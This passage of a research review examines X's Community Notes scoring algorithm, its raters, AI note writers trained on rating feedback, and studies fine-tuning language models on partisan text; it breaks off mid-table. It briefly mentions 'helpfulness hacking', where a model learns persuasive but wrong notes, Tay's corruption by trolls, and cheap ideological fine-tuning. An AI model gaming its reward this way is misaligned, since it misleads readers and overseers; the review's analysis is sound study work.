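The rule that replaced the 84% threshold predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and leniency measures how far one rater departs from that. Each rater and each note also has a factor that represents viewpoint and can be positive or negative. The predicted rating is higher when the two factors have the same sign and lower when the signs differ. Note helpfulness is the approval that remains after accounting for the overall mean, rater leniency and the match in viewpoint.

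Without data on which party a rater supports, the model adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the recorded ratings as closely as possible. Raters who like the same notes end up with similar factors. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared X's factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that the factor aligns with the left-right divide.

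In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the helpfulness term alone determines whether a note appears under a post. The note appears if the term is at least 0.40 and counts as "Not Helpful" if it is −0.08 or below. Later versions also require a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitting process penalizes large values of helpfulness and leniency five times as heavily as large values of the factors. When like-minded raters all approve of a note, the model therefore attributes most of their approval to shared viewpoint and only a little to the note's quality.

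The algorithm also drops some raters. The 2022 version kept only those who had made at least ten ratings and whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts at least 66% of the time. It also excluded members who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters could reverse verdicts about harm, and filtering raters by their agreement with the consensus could plausibly have a similar effect on Community Notes.

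### A worked example

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty are on one side, with a rater factor of +1, and 20 are on the other, with a factor of −1. All 80 like the first note and none of the 20 do, while 70% of each side like the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore leniency and the penalties, and let c be the overall mean plus the note's helpfulness.

For the first note, the model has to predict 1 for the larger side and 0 for the smaller one:

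c + note factor = 1  
c − note factor = 0

The solution is a note factor of 0.5 and a c of 0.5. For the second note, both predictions have to be 0.7, so the note factor is 0 and c is 0.7.

| | Larger side (80) | Smaller side (20) | Plain average | Model's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Second note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first note has the higher plain average, but the second scores higher under the bridging formula. The rule corrects for a skewed pool in the sense that its equations don't include the number of raters on each side, so the result would be the same with 95 raters against five. The credit also helps determine whether a note is displayed. Truong and colleagues put the overall mean in X's data at 0.17, which would give the notes helpfulness scores of 0.33 and 0.53, and only the second is above the display threshold of 0.40.

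The correction depends on several assumptions, including that the two sides are equally far from zero. If the model placed the larger side at +0.4 instead of +1, the first note's credit would rise to 71% and it would win. The model infers these positions from the ratings, and the formula doesn't force them to be symmetrical.

The scoring rule also needs both sides to rate the note. If the 20 never see it, the ratings alone can't separate its quality from its viewpoint, so the penalties determine how much of the ratings is attributed to each. With an overall mean of 0.17, the first note would get a helpfulness score of about 0.14, even lower than when the 20 rejected it. A good note that only one side notices will therefore stay hidden.

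The formula also can't measure whether the 20 resemble the people on their side who never joined. If only unusually moderate members of that side volunteer, their approval will count as the approval of the whole side.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the rule on Twitter users outside the program. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. The team used the December survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a second survey in April 2022, the effect was about 26%.

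The first survey also asked whether the notes were helpful. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes from the older methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. About half of the respondents were Democrats and fewer than a fifth were Republicans, so the smaller party gained more, as the worked example would suggest. A large gap remained in the second survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats but about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

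### Behavior before and after the switch

Twitter introduced the new rule on February 28, 2022, and told members about it through a banner on the rating page. Members who wanted their notes displayed now had a reason to write for the other side as well as their own. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) looks for a change in behavior by comparing English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after it.

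After the switch, the factors of both raters and notes were less sharply divided into two camps. In a network of who consistently supported or opposed whose notes, a measure of how cleanly members split into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%. Members opposed each other more often, but less predictably by camp.

A change in membership could explain this, since the number of raters in the raw data rose from 6,155 to 12,813. Bertani and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with people who had rated in both periods. These raters' factors also became less divided, though by a smaller amount, and they rated notes "helpful" slightly less often. The researchers suggest that newcomers may use negative ratings to build up their rating impact, because it takes less work to spot one flaw in a note than to check all its sources.

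It is unclear whether the notes improved. The team chose 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outsiders judge each one. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The paper's discussion nevertheless associates the switch with more helpful notes. The notes were sampled regardless of their label, so the test compares what members wrote in the two periods and doesn't show whether the new rule was better at choosing which notes to display.

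The study also can't establish that the new rule caused the change in behavior, as Bertani and colleagues acknowledge. It had no control group, and Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days before the switch, which gave members a new subject to argue about. The researchers did not compare topics. The results for people who rated in both periods make new membership a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out the effect of the news.

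### A small group of busy raters

By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had rated at least one note, giving about 184 million ratings in total. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that a fifth of the raters had given about four-fifths of the ratings. In a slightly different dataset from June 2026, which excluded people with fewer than ten ratings, the most active 1% gave 23% of the ratings. On Arena, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast a similar share of the votes, 22%.

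The busiest raters also kept returning to notes on the same people's posts. Nudo and colleagues estimated that the number of different people whose posts were involved would level off at about 430 for a very active rater, compared with about 970 if the same ratings had been spread at random.

The team estimated raters' politics from the 10% of ratings that concerned posts by accounts with a known party leaning. If a note called a Republican's post misleading, a "helpful" rating counted against Republicans and a "not helpful" rating counted in their favor. The same applied to Democrats. Each rater with at least 30 such ratings got a score from −1 (always sided with Democrats) to +1 (always sided with Republicans).

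The raters' average was −0.08, a slight Democratic lean. Among the most active tenth, the distribution was clearly shifted toward Republicans, and the two camps were further apart. So weighting raters by their activity, instead of counting each person once, can reverse the direction in which the pool leans.

These scores also depend on which notes raters see and how strict the raters are. Suppose a rater with no party preference sees 70 notes on Republicans' posts and 30 on Democrats' posts, and finds 60% of each group helpful. That makes 42 ratings against Republicans and 28 for them, and 18 against Democrats and 12 for them. The rater's score is −0.08, which is the average that Nudo and colleagues found. A stricter rater who found only 40% of the same notes helpful would score +0.08. The wide gap between the two camps among busy raters is harder to explain this way, although part of it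 may arise because scores based on more ratings are less noisy.

The team then ran X's published code again without the busiest raters. Removing just ten people took the "Helpful" label away from 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%. When the team removed 10,000 people, the new set of "Not Helpful" notes overlapped with the original one by only 69%. (The paper gives 10,000 raters as about 0.007% of the total, which is a misprint, since 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%.)

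Ten people out of 1.3 million have far more than a proportional share of influence. But the experiment doesn't show that they skewed the verdicts toward either party. Some notes may have lost their label only because they had fewer ratings, regardless of whose ratings were removed. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect depends on who these raters are.

### Disagreements that aren't about left and right

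The bridging formula gives each rater a single factor, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one factor is enough. They fitted the basic model, with two factors for each rater and note, to 212.9 million ratings from the June 2026 data. On a slightly later set of data, they compared how well models with different numbers of factors predicted ratings that had been left out of the fitting. The typical error was 0.377 with no factors and 0.309 with one. Adding a second factor reduced it noticeably, to 0.290, but a third reduced it only to 0.289.

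The first factor appears to match the political left-right divide. Notes on COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine have the most extreme values on the second factor, while notes on immigration divide raters strongly on the first factor but fall near the center of the second. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They inferred this from the notes' topics, since they had no data on whom raters trust, and they acknowledge that the factor may partly reflect region or language.

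They also checked whether the second factor only separated topics. They estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes. The second dimension improved these predictions more than the first did. However, it did not clearly match the institutional-trust factor from the full data, so the test supports a second kind of disagreement but doesn't confirm that it is about institutional trust.

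This disagreement is closely linked to which notes the public sees. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had displayed 71.5% of those near the center of the second factor and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. The two-factor model gave the furthest notes helpfulness scores as low as the single-factor model did, so adding a factor would not by itself raise their scores. It would show who supports them, but X would still have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides or only one.

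The finding means that a pool of raters can be balanced between left and right and still be skewed by self-selection. If most of the raters the program attracted from both parties trusted official sources, or most distrusted them, a model with one factor might not detect the skew.

Displayed notes are also skewed by subject. X displayed 27% of notes about scams and fraud, but 7% of those about elections or immigration. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly found that, around elections, the program leaves too much polarizing content without notes. Raters from both sides can easily agree that a cryptocurrency giveaway is fake, so whether a note is displayed depends partly on how easy it is to agree about its subject.

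Small language communities have a simpler problem, a shortage of raters. The formula can balance the sides only when enough people from each side rate a note. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X displayed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Once Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the gap in display rates disappeared.

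### Simulated raters

Nobody knows for certain which real notes deserved to appear, so Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated raters and notes whose true leanings and helpfulness they had set. When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations, where raters covered only a small share of the notes, as they do on X, it usually missed more than 40%. This suggests that sparse ratings account for many of the missed notes.

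When raters preferred notes from their own side, the algorithm hid a larger number of helpful notes, and a larger share of the notes it published were unhelpful. When they preferred notes from the other side, both problems shrank. It isn't obvious which case is closer to reality. Members often seek out their opponents' posts, but the notes correcting those posts usually come from the members' own side. In the June 2026 data, 71% of notes leaned the same way as their authors.

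Large differences in raters' leniency were especially harmful, causing the algorithm to hide more than 80% of the helpful notes. A politically balanced pool would have the same problem. Truong and colleagues also found that a small minority of raters could keep good notes from appearing by deliberately rating them as unhelpful.

Some of these error rates sound worse than they are. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as an error if the algorithm publishes it, although it is almost as helpful as one at 0.40. In the simulations without bias or sabotage, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones a perfect algorithm would choose. The hidden notes are the greater loss, because nobody outside the program benefits from them.

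### Why Republicans' posts get more notes

In a 2025 study, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The study covered English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. According to its abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025), Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users, and bias among the raters could not explain the difference.

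The argument against partisan bias relies on the bridging rule, which requires a note to have support from both sides, so Democrats can't flag a Republican's post on their own. According to Wolfson College, Oxford, raters found 10% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 7% of those on Democrats' posts. If contributors had been attacking Republicans over trivial points, one would expect raters to find a smaller share of those notes helpful.

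However, the rule protects only part of the process, because members freely choose which posts to write notes on and no algorithm balances their choices. If both sets of figures describe the same notes, the difference in success rates, 10% versus 7%, accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from members proposing more notes on Republicans' posts. The higher success rate may also have other explanations, because success rates vary so much by subject. If more of the notes on Republicans' posts concerned fake images or scams, and more of those on Democrats' posts concerned immigration, notes on Republicans' posts would succeed more often even if both parties were equally careless with the truth.

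Even with equal numbers of users from each party, Republicans' posts could have attracted more notes without containing a larger share of false claims. Wojcik and colleagues found that a tweet's number of views was the main predictor of whether it got a note, so Republicans' posts would have attracted more notes if they reached more people on X during this period. Particular accounts may also have played a role. In the sample that Nudo and colleagues studied using party labels from Renault's team, the notes concern posts by 20,889 Democratic accounts and 18,251 Republican ones, so any excess of notes on Republicans' posts must come from more notes per account.

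Science 2.0, an opinion blog, argues that Republicans are only caught more often. SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?*, an analysis of German notes, argues that checking one side more often need not mean bias, and cites research linking disinformation with right-wing and populist attitudes. Republicans may have shared more misleading posts in this period, and members may also have looked harder for misleading posts from Republicans.

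The program's history is a reason not to treat the number of flags as a direct measure of misinformation. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that, early on, members wrote most of their notes on posts by users who seemed to lean liberal. The share of notes on Republicans' posts rose as the program grew and its membership broadened. The posts may have changed over those years, but the group of volunteers choosing which ones to check also changed.

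## A model trained on Community Notes ratings

X also uses the ratings from Community Notes to train an AI system that writes notes. In June 2026 this system, the Community Writer, produced about half of the notes that X displayed. Its training goal differs from those in the earlier cases, because a note succeeds only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

### The 2025 proposal

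*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AI models write notes alongside people while only people rate them. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. The paper also suggested a training method called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a variant of RLHF in which the reward is a predicted helpfulness score. A reward model predicts how several types of raters would judge each draft note, and the system combines these predictions into the score that the bridging formula would probably give the note. It then trains the writing model to produce notes with high scores.

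In the earlier example of 80 raters on one side and 20 on the other, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would favor the note that only the larger side liked, while RLCF would favor the one that 70% of each side liked.

Li and colleagues expected problems too. A model that maximizes rated helpfulness may learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It may also settle on one bland style that offends nobody, so they suggested rewarding novelty as well. People might also lose interest in writing notes, or be unable to rate all the notes that AI produced.

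### How the Community Writer works

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Outside developers can build AI writers, but each writer has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers rate its work. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, the Community Writer, as it ran from June 2 to June 29, 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

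The process starts with posts that X users have questioned by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. The Notable Post Model predicts which of these posts will eventually display a note. It uses the post's text and engagement, the author's following, and what happened to earlier notes on that author's posts.

Two language models then research each chosen post on the web and on X, and each model either writes up to three drafts or declines. One, Grok 4.20, works from detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, needs only brief ones because SpaceXAI trained it further on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful. The paper describes this training only in general terms, so it is unclear how closely the training follows the RLCF proposal. A small model trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each language model.

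Several filters check the drafts. The Helpfulness Rejector, another Grok model trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether X would display the note. A second filter compares the draft with the 100 latest successes and the 100 latest failures. A third checks whether the cited sources support what the note says about a picture or video.

Once volunteers start rating a submitted note, the Deletion Model checks the ratings every 60 seconds and withdraws the note if it is unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings when its confidence is very high. It counts ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters separately, so it can detect when only one side likes a note.

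The table follows the posts in the largest of the four feeds that X supplies to AI writers.

| Stage | Posts, June 2–29, 2026 |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the Notable Post Model | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted for rating | 8,981 |
| Had a note displayed | 946 |

Almost 99% of the posts dropped out before any volunteer could rate a note from the Community Writer. Volunteers' past ratings still influenced which posts dropped out, because the models had been trained on those ratings.

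Whether X displayed a note is an imperfect measure of what raters thought of it, since a note also needs enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the main scoring formula works out to roughly

helpfulness score = average approval × k/(k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings. Average approval is what remains after allowing for the overall mean, each rater's leniency and any shared viewpoint. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that met every condition of the main scorer except the helpfulness threshold. About a third of them had enough average approval and lacked only ratings. A model that learned to treat such notes as failures would repeat a problem with Meta's reward model, which counted every reply without a heart as a negative example.

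Early deletion also gives the first few raters more influence. A note that X would have displayed after 30 ratings may disappear after three. It then joins the list of recent failures used to judge new drafts, so one mistaken deletion could count against similar notes later.

### Results in June 2026

The Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using 22% of all ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as anyone else's, and it used about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note. Deletion accounts for some of this difference in ratings, because volunteers no longer see a note once the system withdraws it.

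Miller and colleagues are evaluating their employer's product, but outsiders can check these shares because X publishes the ratings and the released code lists the writer's accounts. The contribution of CN Grok's training is harder to judge, because the evaluation treats the whole system as one writer, and the choice of posts, the filters and the deletions also raise its success rate. Other developers may not be able to copy the training, since X forbids them to train a foundation model on its content.

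Some of the paper's interpretations go beyond its data. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that people saw no need to write an alternative. Some of these posts may not have interested any human writer.

### A field test of a different AI writer

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Neither works for X, though both had helped write the 2025 proposal with X's staff. Their system used Grok-4-fast for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing, and they did not train either model on Community Notes ratings. The test therefore gives some idea of how well AI notes do without RLCF, although the system used X's small model trained on ratings as a final quality check.

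The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On the program's 0-to-1 rating scale, neutral raters scored the AI notes 0.098 higher than the human ones, and left-leaning raters scored them 0.095 higher. Right-leaning raters scored them only 0.012 higher, a difference that is probably too small to distinguish from zero.

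A second version of the analysis uses each rater's exact factor, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × rater factor − 0.190 × (rater factor)²

The AI notes' advantage is 0.100 at a factor of −0.5 and 0.013 at +0.5. It disappears at about +0.55 on the right but not until about −1 on the left. So although the AI notes did better on average in all three groups, the most right-leaning raters may have preferred the human ones. But the fitted curve is least reliable at its ends, where there are fewer raters.

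The choice of sources may partly explain why the right was less impressed, though Li and Bakker did not test this. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of notes written by people. It also cited the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often, while people cited posts on X far more. Raters who distrust mainstream news outlets may mark a note down for relying on them, which would fit the second kind of disagreement that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

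X displayed only 13.07% of the AI writer's notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones, even though the AI writer's notes were rated better. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had questioned a post, so people often wrote their notes first, and those notes had longer to collect ratings. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51. If two notes with these numbers of ratings both have an average approval of 0.50, Laprevotte's formula gives the first a score of about 0.36 and the second about 0.43. Only the second passes the display threshold of 0.40.

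To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 to 0.18. But when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favored the AI note and 13.2% favored the human one.

Raters also chose the label "note not needed" more often for AI notes, in 36.6% of their critical ratings compared with 25.7% for human notes. They often did so because the note corrected a joke or an opinion.

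The R Street Institute compared all AI notes with all human notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found the opposite pattern in display rates. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The choice of posts probably explains much of this gap, because people can write notes on any post, while AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's test had about twice the display rate that R Street found for all human notes.

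R Street also looked only at notes on which raters had reached a verdict. Among these, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. This removes the effect of missing ratings, but the AI and human notes were still on different posts.

### The decline of human note writing

AI's share of the notes shown to the public grew quickly. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of them each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Indicator criticized X for handing a project meant to empower users to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", who had set up their bots in ways that favored certain languages and topics.

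The June figures suggest that much of this influence belongs to X's parent company, whose Community Writer runs under several accounts. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them. A displayed note has support from raters on both sides, but that support doesn't show that the raters would choose a program in which AI writes most of the notes.

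Human writers had begun to leave before AI writers arrived. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The paper also cites research that linked Grok's introduction on X to lower engagement with Community Notes.

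X never displays about 90% of notes, which could discourage the people who write them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the display threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Publication raised the chance of writing another note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 3.3-point decrease to a 23.5-point increase, so it is unclear whether publication has much effect.

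R Street found that people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, so AI had not yet displaced them in volume. But fewer of their notes may now reach the public. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed daily rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them in September 2026, everyone else's displayed notes, including those by other AI writers, came to 89% of the September 2025 total (1.86 × 0.48).

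### How the training loop could work

As AI writes more of the notes, its output makes up more of the training data for later models. CN Grok learns from notes that raters liked, filters hold back drafts that seem likely to fail, and volunteers rate the rest. SpaceXAI can then use the new ratings to train the next version. If a filter wrongly rejects a certain kind of note, volunteers never rate those notes, so the mistake doesn't appear in the data. In the largest feed, no note was submitted for 88% of the posts that had a draft.

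The Notable Post Model has a similar weakness. It learns from whether any writer's note was displayed on a post. As the Community Writer's share of notes grows, the posts it skips become less likely to get a displayed note, so skipping them looks like the right decision.

X's submission limits also give developers who want to publish as many notes as possible a reason to avoid divisive subjects. An AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. If raters rejected none of its notes and X displayed them at the rates Andreou and Sirivianos found for notes in general, an established writer that covered only elections and immigration would have a hit rate of 7% and could submit 29 notes a day. One that covered only scams would have a rate of 27% and could submit 500. The incentive may be weaker in practice, because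 R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

People still provide every rating, so this loop is less closed than one where a model grades its own work. They also write notes on posts that AI misses. In June, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. If people keep writing fewer notes, there will be fewer of these examples to learn from.

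The raters may also change. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to members' ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) found that the people who rated these drafts were more politically polarized than those who rated other notes and had given more ratings, an average of 936 each compared with 252. Suggestions from raters with extreme factors were followed by smaller improvements in a note's helpfulness score.

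About 5% of the suggestions objected to the use of AI in Community Notes, and the system adopted few of them. If members who dislike AI notes stop rating them, the remaining ratings will make the notes look more popular than they are. De and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that aversion to AI may be one reason Collaborative Notes had a median of only five raters. Notes generally need about ten ratings before X displays them, and X displayed only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes.

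### What bridging protects against

No published study has measured whether training on Community Notes shifted a model's politics left or right. Miller and colleagues report how many notes succeeded, but not the political slant of the notes or the party of the people whose posts the system chose. They present CN Grok as a specialized note-writing model and don't say that the Grok chatbot was trained on the same data.

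Bridging makes a model less likely to shift toward pleasing only the larger side, because most of its notes would then stay hidden and its submission limit would fall. This protection is weaker if people manipulate the algorithm. Laprevotte cites research showing that accounts can do so by pretending to agree across party lines.

The choice of posts has no such protection. Renault and colleagues found that Community Notes had flagged far more posts by Republicans than by Democrats, and the Notable Post Model uses an author's history of receiving notes as an input. It could therefore send more Republican posts to the writing models, and the resulting notes would add to those authors' histories. This would be reasonable if the same accounts kept posting misleading claims. But if volunteers had only watched those accounts more closely, the system would continue the imbalance even if every note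 it wrote was accurate and had support from both parties.

Bridging also controls only which notes X displays. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a protest against Donald Trump in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and X never displayed the note. But screenshots of the draft spread, CJR reported, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the draft in a post that was later deleted.

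SpaceXAI already has some of the data needed to look for a political effect. On a randomly chosen 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit a note by Grok 4.20 alongside the one by CN Grok. Comparing how left-leaning and right-leaning raters rated the notes in each pair would show whether the two models' notes differ in political appeal. To find out whether the training changed the model's own answers, a researcher would need to put the same political questions to CN Grok and to the version of Grok it was built from.

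## Models fine-tuned on the writing of one political community

Users influence most chatbots through ratings, but a model can also learn directly from what a community writes. Researchers have tested this by training separate copies of one model on left-wing and right-wing text and comparing them. Because the copies start out identical, a consistent difference between them most likely comes from the text.

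### Tay and CommunityLM

Microsoft produced the best-known early case by accident when it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that based its replies on its interactions with users, on March 23, 2016. Tay soon began posting inflammatory tweets, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The company blamed an attack by trolls. The episode showed how quickly a motivated group can corrupt a system that relies on input from whoever chooses to use it. But because the trolls were trying to make Tay offensive, its tweets are poor evidence of what ordinary Twitter users thought.

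Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) instead used tweets from committed partisans in *CommunityLM*. They classified American users by the politicians they followed, counting someone as a Democrat, for example, if that person followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. They then trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on about 4.76 million tweets from Democrats, and another on the same number from Republicans.

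Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers did this for 30 public figures and groups and compared the average scores with a national survey of 3,080 adults. In about 97% of cases, the copies correctly predicted which party liked the person or group more, compared with 70% for answering "Democrats" every time.

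This measure is coarse because it ignores how far apart the parties are. A simple search for tweets containing each name or surname scored 93%, so the training added little to what a search could find. Accuracy fell to 85% when the prompt was only the name. About two-thirds of the tweets that the copies generated for the main test already appeared in their training data. Both copies rated Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, quite highly, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to Twitter's unrepresentative users.

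### Left and right copies on practical tasks

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues trained copies of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text. They used separate sets of text from Reddit and from news outlets, and first removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful.

The researchers measured the change with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative). RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing replies, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

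Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news text changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues think this is because people on social media argue more about social issues and the news covers more economics. Training longer or on more text did not push the scores to the extremes.

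The team then trained the partisan RoBERTa copies on identical data to detect hate speech and misinformation. On hate speech against Black people, the copy trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 out of 100 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. On hate speech against White people, they scored 85.1 and 86.9. The right-leaning Reddit copy broke the pattern by doing worst of the four on hate speech against men. In the misinformation task, left-leaning copies were stricter with right-leaning news outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-leaning copies did the reverse.

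These differences are modest, but they appeared in a practical task, not just in a questionnaire. A platform that used such a model to moderate posts could treat groups differently without asking the model a political question.

### GPT-4chan and RightWingGPT

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, later one of the researchers behind OpenAssistant, fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board known for hate speech and far-right extremism. The Next Web reported that the training data contained more than 134.5 million posts. Kilcher then used bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post over 30,000 messages on the board in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022).

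GPT-4chan imitated the board's hostility and distrust well, but Kilcher tested it on general benchmarks, not on a left-right scale. He emphasized that it slightly beat other models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient explains that this does not make it more truthful. The models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so training that only made the answers more random would have raised the score.

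A later remake, frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, had the opposite result. It was trained on over two million /pol/ threads, starting from Qwen 2.5 7B, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5. The developers suggest that conspiracy theories and satire in the threads made the model worse at choosing facts.

David Rozado's RightWingGPT (2023) is a GPT-3 Davinci model fine-tuned on right-leaning answers that he assembled, as Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) describes, rather than on the writing of a political community. The data included 354 answers to questions from 11 political tests and 489 longer answers, according to Rozado's account as quoted in *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread. A Manhattan Institute brief reported that the model consistently gave right-leaning answers to questions with political connotations and that the computing cost only $300.

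Rozado's first right-leaning model shows that one person can cheaply choose a model's politics. But its training data contained answers to political tests, so its right-leaning score on one of those tests could partly reflect memorized answers. Rozado later built left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo for about $2,000. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that he trained the right-wing version on sources such as National Review and the left-wing version on sources such as The New Yorker.

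### Posts from Truth Social and Reddit

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) came closer to training on the writing of a particular platform's users. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on either 9,000 examples from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, or 11,000 from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, first selected posts that clearly expressed the intended ideology, then wrote an instruction that each post could answer.

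Training on raw posts without instructions produced little of the intended lean, while training on the paired examples moved the models in the expected direction on the Political Compass Test. GPT-4 also scored, from 0 (left) to 20 (right), the models' answers to questions about subjects such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the right-trained Llama's scores rose close to 20. But there were only five of these questions, and one was a duplicate.

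Agiza and colleagues also made smaller preference datasets, with 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer recommends Fox News and Breitbart as sources, and the rejected one recommends the New York Times and the BBC. Direct preference optimization on these pairs also shifted the models' political leanings, and it produced better-written answers than training on posts did.

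However, Llama 3 70B wrote both answers in each pair, so these models learned from an AI's version of each side. The filter also removed posts with no political content, which probably made both communities look more partisan than they were.

### Slanted answers about economics

The strongest recent experiment needed far less data and no openly partisan text. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Claude write left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions. The answers used dry academic prose and did not mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

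They asked the copies open-ended questions in ten other categories, including criminal justice, health, the environment and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The original model averaged about 0.58. The table shows how much fine-tuning on each of several training sets changed that average.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
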